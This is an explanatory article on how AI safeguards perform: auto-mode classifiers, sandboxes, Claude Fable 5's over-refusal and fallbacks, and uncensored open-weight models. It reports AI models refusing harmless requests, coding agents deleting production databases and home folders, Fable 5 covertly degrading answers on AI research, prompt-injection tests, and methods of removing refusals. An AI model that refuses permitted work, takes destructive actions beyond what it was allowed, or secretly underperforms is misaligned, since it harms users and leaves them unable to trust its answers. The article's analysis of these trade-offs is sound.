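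### The cost of a false block

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session contains many actions. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. If a false block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail for no good reason, and many users would probably go back to bypass mode. In auto mode, a false block usually costs one retry, in which the agent finds another way to do the work. A session with 200 checked actions would need fewer than one such retry on average.

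The filter alone would produce about 17 false blocks in the same session. In roughly a quarter of such sessions, the false blocks would reach the limit of 20, and the agent would have to stop and ask the user. The second check therefore makes it practical to leave an agent working for hours.

False blocks probably aren't independent, since an unusual project may set off the same mistake repeatedly. They would then be concentrated in fewer sessions. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 26 checked actions to have a 10% chance of one. Gusto's figure also includes correct blocks, so it cannot confirm the 0.4% rate.

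Retries also give an agent more chances to do something dangerous, which is why it has to stop after a few blocks. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The actual risk is likely lower, because a classifier that has blocked an action once will probably block a similar one again.

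### Can people spot a dangerous command?

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how many dangerous actions users would miss themselves. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to use a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved it.

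The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and the classifier seem to have found some of the same commands difficult, which reduces the benefit of using both.

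The testers did far worse than the participants in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, who could quickly check whether an alarm was real. Users often can't tell from a permission prompt whether a command is dangerous, because the prompt shows the command and not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup program, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the program contains. Danger was also much rarer in the coding study, where each tester saw a single dangerous command.

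The study has several weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working on a company's database. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If that depended on how quickly people worked, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start, and fatigue would explain only part of the decline. The study also measured only misses. A system that blocked every command would have caught 100%, so the 89% is impressive only alongside the low false-block rate, which Anthropic measured separately on its own employees' work.

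Still, the gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it. Even if programmers were four times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would miss nearly half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for the people who do review every command closely, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

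### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

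These sessions were not a random sample, because a safety system had flagged them. Comparing the risk of ordinary sessions would also require knowing how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode caused a large increase in harm, but the tester study is stronger evidence that auto mode is safer.

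Anthropic, which sells the product, produced both studies. It also paid for some outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public, and the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It then caught about half of the attacks it had missed, including ones that Anthropic had never seen, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

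A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so most of the protection came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself.

### Tests by independent researchers

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates in harder conditions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on requests that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what was allowed, and it blocked 32% of the harmless actions that reached the classifier. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, and the classifier never checks those edits. Ji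 and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their requests were unlike ordinary use.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode reduced harm only modestly. The study used 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to damage, for example because a project file contained hostile instructions. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. It safely completed 44% of tasks with auto mode and 57% with no approval. The agent and the classifier were models from other developers, and the runs without approval did not use Claude Code, so these figures may not reflect how auto mode performs with Claude.

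Wu and colleagues argue that the main problem is missing information rather than a badly chosen threshold. They built a second set of tasks in which the danger was hidden inside a program the user asked the agent to run. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. A classifier given only the text can't reliably tell the two apart. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

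Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a short report of the resulting changes and decides whether to keep or undo them. When they used Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, harm on the hidden-danger tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

This worked only when the approving model saw the real effects. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, only 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. Many users would probably stop using a safeguard like that within a day. A typical approval with Caper takes only about three seconds, but Caper can undo only changes made inside the isolated copy. It can't take back an email or a payment,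 so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command. Wu and colleagues also tested it partly on tasks they had designed themselves, without an attacker trying to deceive it.

### OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent can work without asking. By default it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it needs approval for anything more, such as using the internet. In Claude Code, an optional sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A session that would have had 100 prompts would then have 16, well short of the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. But a sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly, and Anthropic considers its own laborious to maintain.

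The remaining prompts still drove Codex users away from the safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or wrote overly broad allow rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python". One had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks. Anthropic found the same workarounds, which suggests that the problem doesn't come from one product's design.

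OpenAI, too, had a model review the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

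The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Its false-block rate was therefore 0.9% if the users were always right, but tired users approve dangerous commands too, so some of the rejections may have been correct. It also rejected 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, while Anthropic's classifier caught 83%. Artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so these figures don't show which system is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

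### Data lost without approvals

On the evening of February 26, 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers, while running with permission checks off. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes his own mistakes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so on the new one Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything again.

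Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but it had already created some of them. He then told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it into its working folder, so Terraform's record now described the school's real systems. When the agent proposed a command that would delete everything in the record, he thought it sounded sensible and let it run.

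The command erased two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

A permission prompt might have prevented the first mistake. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the agent was already creating resources while he was still wondering why there were so many. A prompt would have been much less likely to save the database, because he knew the deletion command was coming and agreed with it. It would have shown him the same command, but not that the state file had changed. A report of what the command was about to delete, like the ones Caper produces, would have been more useful.

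After the accident, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and began reviewing every plan himself. He also turned on deletion protection for the database and created backups that Terraform does not control. These last two measures may well outlast the manual reviews, since they almost never interfere with ordinary work. Grigorev thinks the best protection is to give an agent no access to live systems, because a capable agent can often find a way around a blocked command.

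In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files. OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's entire home folder by mistake. Willison (2026) quotes the head of the Codex team as saying this happened most often in Full Access mode with both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer off. A sandbox limited to the project folder would probably have prevented most of the damage. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports an earlier case, in which Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a Greek photographer's entire drive while he was using a mode that runs commands without asking. He had most of the files on another drive.

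Such cases show that agents without checks can destroy data, but not how much the missing checks add to the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, or 28%, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. The 28% is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this is weak evidence that bypassing the prompts adds almost no risk, because the two figures cover different groups of users and people who report an accident don't always mention which mode they were using. If the added risk is small, it may be because people who see the prompts approve nearly everything anyway.

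## Claude Fable 5's safeguards and their loosening

A chat model's usual safeguard is blunter than a permission prompt, because the model declines to help. When a model refuses a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*, the user gets no answer unless another model provides one.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 similar questions that a model should refuse, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) extended the idea to about 80,000 machine-written prompts. In its tests, models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

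Such scores don't measure how often a model refuses in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions likely to confuse it. Some newer tests count refusals on everyday work. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, gave the same tasks to two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Both models completed 917 tasks. Fable 5 refused another 26 that Opus 4.8 finished, or nearly 3% of the total. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so most of the 26 were probably harmless.

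### How people react to refusals

The wording of a refusal affects how much it annoys people. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans put questions to chatbots and rate eight answers each. Before each question, participants read a harmless or malicious motive to imagine having. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered safer information on a related topic, answered in full, or gave what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the chatbot answers in general terms, leaves out anything a person could act on, and doesn't mention that it is holding back.

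In a study by Zheng and colleagues, participants preferred full answers, even when they were playing someone malicious. Flat refusals most lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered these ratings less than half as much. Yet the nine language models the researchers tested rarely complied partially, and the reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial compliance last.

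The study measured what people said they would do after reading one prepared answer. Someone who says they are less willing to use a chatbot again may still use it the next day, particularly if it is the best one available. Participants were also acting out a motive, so a refusal didn't stop them from finishing any work of their own.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company considered the model capable enough at hacking and biology to help someone cause serious harm, so it added safeguards to the public version. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, screened conversations with classifiers, and kept users' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

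Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers' threshold. Anthropic wanted to block clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, which either an attacker or a defender might make. It also blocked a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that a safeguard stops deliberately so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin gives some protection against attempts to trick the classifier, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the threshold may only reach something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch, and in biology it covered almost everything.

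A blocked request usually went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in what is called a *fallback*. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and gets Opus 4.8's answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves.

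A fallback makes a false block much less harmful. Someone who asks how asthma medicine works still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, probably a good one, and may hardly notice the difference. The fallback is less helpful to a scientist who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 couldn't do the job.

### How much it blocked

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", which triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A day or so later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. AIChief reports that Fable 5 also declined to explain what causes hay fever or how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, but did explain what cancer and DNA are. Opus 4.8 usually gave correct answers to the questions Fable 5 declined.

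Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a mix of ten tests | Tasks with a fallback | About 8% |
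| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks refused | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be correct, because most people rarely ask about biology or hacking, while the tests contain many science questions. An average over all sessions also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are spread across users. Suppose one user in fifty is a biologist or security engineer who hits a fallback in every session, and everyone else hits one in 2% of sessions. The average is then just under 4%, even though the model is nearly useless for the specialists' main work.

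Results from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, show the same contrast. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity, so the company let Opus 4.8 handle whatever Fable 5 refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA questions after Fable 5 refused them. These are exam questions with known answers, so nearly all of the refusals were presumably false blocks.

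### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic also restricted help with building advanced AI models. At first, if a request seemed to concern this work, the safeguards made Fable 5's answer worse without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

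Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on biology and hacking.

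*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false blocks. Anthropic therefore expected false blocks to rise, at least for a while, once the limits became visible.

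The hidden version was the better safeguard if judged only by its false blocks. But it gave every AI researcher a reason to doubt ordinary answers, since a deliberately weakened answer looks much like a mistake. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so the suspicion would nearly always be wrong, but users had no way to check. The same problem is a reason for caution about partial compliance, which participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated the best kind of refusal. Those answers gave no sign that the chatbot was holding back, and people might rate them lower if they knew.

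### A stricter classifier after the suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do what the Amazon report described, and it considered this work routine defence that fell within the safety margin. It still trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during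 ordinary coding and debugging.

*Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an idea of the drawbacks, based on tests that Mercor, an AI benchmarking company, ran before and after the model's suspension.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from live data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

On the two software tests together, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 fell by about half, from about 20 percentage points to 9.5. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier but doesn't report how many tasks fell back. The explanation is plausible because the loss was concentrated in debugging, where Anthropic had predicted more false blocks, and performance on the professional tasks hardly changed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that coding was more restricted and basic biology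 questions were blocked.

Political pressure over the seat-belt interlock came from people who objected to false blocks. Here a government reacted to one reported bypass, and every customer lost access to the model for 19 days, even though the bypass apparently gave nobody a new ability. The reaction hurt Anthropic far more than users' complaints had. A developer who has been through this has a strong reason to keep a wide safety margin, whether or not it prevents much harm.

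### Loosening in August and September

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in early August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

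If the new classifier catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were false blocks even by Anthropic's own standard. It is unclear whether the new classifier does, because Anthropic published no miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which could serve a good or bad purpose. Anthropic attributes the 85% drop in fallbacks to a classifier that is better at telling requests apart. The detailed rules make that believable, but a higher threshold for triggering the classifier could have produced the same drop while missing more harmful requests.

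The loosening didn't satisfy everyone. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a user who joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, also came with looser cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets the model look for security flaws in software, though it still may not write code to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore includes requests that Anthropic had previously meant to block, so it overstates how much more accurate the classifier became.

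Specialists noticed much less improvement. LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, had Fable 5.1 attempt biology tasks 10,552 times the day it was released. The model refused every long task, and in one set on drug development it answered only 7 of 100. It almost always refused work on dangerous microbes, as Anthropic intended, but also refused to interpret how a patient's genes affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about zebrafish or mice.

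Many of the refusals came partway through a task. Outside the biosecurity tests, the model had typically run about four commands before the safeguards stopped it, so a scientist could lose a partly finished analysis. The refusal rate also depended on the software around the model. On one benchmark it was 17% with one agent program and 49% with another, so it is hard to give a single false-block rate for the model.

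Engineers in fields close to cybersecurity had similar trouble. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench, which covers site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), needed help from a fallback model. Without that help, the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%.

### Whether the strict start was justified

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to a wide margin was to refine the classifiers before launch, which would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. Starting with a wide margin let those people use the model while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Anthropic also stresses that a single missed attempt to make biological weapons might be catastrophic, while a false block usually means someone gets a slightly worse answer. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could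 give a would-be weapons maker abilities they could not find elsewhere.

The dates support the claim about delay. The narrower biology classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch. Nearly three of those weeks fell within the suspension, when Anthropic had other urgent work, so the delay might otherwise have been somewhat shorter. The argument about catastrophe is harder to check because it relies largely on Anthropic's own tests of what the model can do. It is also a much better reason to block requests that could plausibly help build a weapon than to block questions about hay fever.

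Critics object mainly to whom the limits affect and who sets them. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits hinder people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic can use its best model for AI research while denying that use to others, which he thinks will increase the imbalance of power. Goldman quotes both. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds the practical objection that outsiders can't directly measure a model that sometimes hands its work to another, and that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

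Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". That seems fair. For most users, launching with strict safeguards was probably better than delaying, because the fallback gave them at least what they had before. The case is weaker for researchers in the blocked fields, who gained little from the launch and were still waiting in September.

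### Verified access

Anthropic loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. The Cyber Verification Program serves security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program serves biologists. Biologists in the latter use a Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other areas stay in place.

A higher threshold makes sense for people Anthropic has verified, because a request to design a protein from a known laboratory is more likely to be harmless than one from an anonymous account. Someone could still steal a verified account or misuse their own, and a looser safeguard would then miss more harmful requests.

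The programmes grew slowly. At launch, Anthropic said some biologists would get access within weeks. By September, it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply for newer models too. Verification probably suits a large company better than a student or a small laboratory abroad, and these smaller users also have the least power to negotiate an exception.

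### Whether blocked users switched

Neither Anthropic nor the independent testers have published figures on how many blocked users moved to a less guarded model. The available evidence is indirect. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study said flat refusals made them less willing to return, and Fable 5's users complained publicly, but neither group's later behaviour is known. Many users might be expected to stay, because the fallback answers most harmless questions without their having to leave, and because Fable 5 still led Mercor's software ranking after its score fell.

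Switching would also have different consequences here than in most of the earlier cases. A driver who disables a seat-belt interlock loses their own protection, whereas Fable 5's classifiers mainly protect other people from the user. A harmless biologist who switches to another company's model therefore doesn't make anyone less safe. When a malicious user switches, the safeguard succeeds if the other model is much weaker, but does almost no good if an equally capable one will help. How much the safeguard achieves could change quickly as competing models improve, including uncensored models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

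Anthropic could use data it already has to test whether false blocks drive people away. The August update suddenly reduced false blocks for people who ask about everyday biology but changed little for those who work in virology. If blocks do drive people away, retention in the first group should have risen relative to the second after the update. Account records wouldn't show where the people who left had gone, so the company would also have to ask them.

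## Open-weight models with refusals removed

Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own servers, so it can change the safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an *open-weight model* gives up that control, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own hardware. They can also train or edit the refusals out of it, which makes it an uncensored model. The developer can't see this happen, and the altered model can run without an internet connection.

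### How many there are

Most people who share open-weight models use a website called Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), users published 3,471 original uncensored models there between January 2024 and March 2026. People also made 8,164 compressed copies of these models to run on ordinary computers. Until late 2025, about 89 originals appeared each month. Then a new tool automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Roughly 44% of the originals date from the last four and a half months of the survey.

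10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no label for harmless applications, so even a program for summarising documents would count as ambiguous. A language model assigned the labels, and 10a Labs did not check them against human judgement.

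An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller share of malicious applications. Two security professionals examined GitHub projects by hand and identified 229 applications built on uncensored models. Most seemed to have benign purposes. The reviewers classed 14, or 6%, as malicious, all of them for adult or otherwise offensive role-play and storytelling. The two studies define malice differently and cover different periods, so the gap between 6% and 25% doesn't show that the applications have become more dangerous.

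Downloads are only a rough guide to how widely people use these models, because one person can download the same model many times. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of uncensored models on Hugging Face (each repository usually hosts one model), with at least 43.1 million downloads in total by September 2025. For comparison, a single unmodified model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million. Nobody can calculate the number of users or a removal rate from these figures.

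The surveys also differ in what they count. Sokhansanj searched for terms including "uncensored" and "roleplay", and some role-play models may still have their refusals. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, including some that never had refusals to remove. The most popular model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B, which its developer had released without any moderation.

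### How often they comply

Sokhansanj tested whether modified models stop refusing by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. One request was for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance.

The journal published a two-page correction, Sokhansanj (2026), in January. An earlier version of the study, which 10a Labs cites, put the average for modified models at 74.1%. It is therefore safer to treat the percentages as approximate.

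The five unmodified models were also a small and uneven group. One complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Lin and colleagues made a closer comparison, testing altered models against the models they came from. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 21% to 78% in one group of models and from 13% to 68% in another. The two studies used different requests and scoring methods, so their agreement is good evidence that removing refusals usually works.

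Not everyone would agree that all of Sokhansanj's requests are unsafe, though. He based some of them on Chinese regulations, and one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people outside China would consider refusing that request a false block.

### Why copies outlast takedowns

In several of the earlier cases, the operator could put the safeguard back. The FAA restored the altitude warning at Guam, and Uber turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. The developer of an open-weight model can release a new version with stronger refusals but can't change the copies people already have.

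Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model from its site, but by then other people may have repackaged it and posted it under their own accounts. Each original has an average of 2.4 such copies, and popular ones have many more. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies. Hugging Face also can't delete copies from other sites or from people's own computers. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified were also available on at least one of five other platforms.

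After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had posted 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs reports that other copies of these models remain elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 can still be found. Tracing them would be a good way to measure what a takedown achieves.

Uncensored models also differ from most of the earlier cases because one person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and everyone else can download the result. In 1974, every driver who wanted to get rid of the seat-belt interlock had to disable it in their own car or find someone to do it. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one.

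The supply therefore depends on the few people most determined to strip a model, and much less on how annoyed the average user is. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to strip a new model, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one uncensored version appears is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

If the developer made the model so much less annoying that each person's chance of releasing an uncensored version fell to 0.5%, the probability of one appearing would still be about 99.3%. At 0.1%, it would be about 63%. The real numbers are unknown, but to prevent an uncensored version, a developer would clearly have to remove nearly everyone's motive to release one.

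### Why people want them

People who make uncensored models often state what the models are for. Lin and colleagues looked for these purposes in the models' descriptions and tags. A model could have several, so the shares of models with each purpose add up to more than 100%.

| Declared purpose | Models | Share of all 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
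| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Sex and fiction are far more common labels in this list than hacking. But the people who published the models chose the labels, and users may want the models for something else. A criminal could use a model labelled "general" as easily as one labelled for hacking.

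*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum where people discuss running open-weight models at home, reports some of the users' own reasons. Some members complained that commercial models' filters were "paternalistic" and wanted to set their own safety standards. Others wanted to write horror stories or take part in erotic role-play, which its defenders considered a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

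Some people object to the power that safeguards give AI companies. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026) that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also worries that powerful people will have unrestricted models while everyone else has restricted ones.

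Uncensored models also have professional uses. Security researchers can use them to study attacks, and a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre told NPR that police could use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Some companies have built uncensored models for security work. Others sell access to uncensored chat. One of these commissioned its own uncensored model from a well-known producer, and volunteers then repackaged that model 73 times.

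Finally, some people want help with crimes. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also describes a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls and was told about a tool for removing refusals. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models, most of them advertising applications. These examples show that criminals are interested in the models, but not how many use them or how much the models help.

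### False blocks and correct refusals

Over-refusal can explain only the demand for uncensored models from people whose requests were harmless. A novelist may switch to one because an ordinary model refused to write a murder scene, and a security engineer may switch because it refused to explain a piece of malware. A more accurate safeguard might have kept both from switching. Someone planning a phishing campaign would still have a reason to switch, because even a perfectly accurate safeguard would refuse to help.

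Many users are harder to classify. A developer may decide that its model should not write erotica, even for adults. When the model refuses, it is following the developer's rules correctly, but a user who sees nothing wrong with erotica will consider the refusal a false block. Making the model better at applying the rules wouldn't satisfy this user, so the developer would have to change them. Adult role-play can also be harmful. Lin and colleagues describe a commercial role-play service with more than 14,000 active users where some prompts reportedly involved child sexual abuse.

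People who object to companies setting a model's limits may never have had a harmless request refused, and they would probably still object if every refusal were reasonable.

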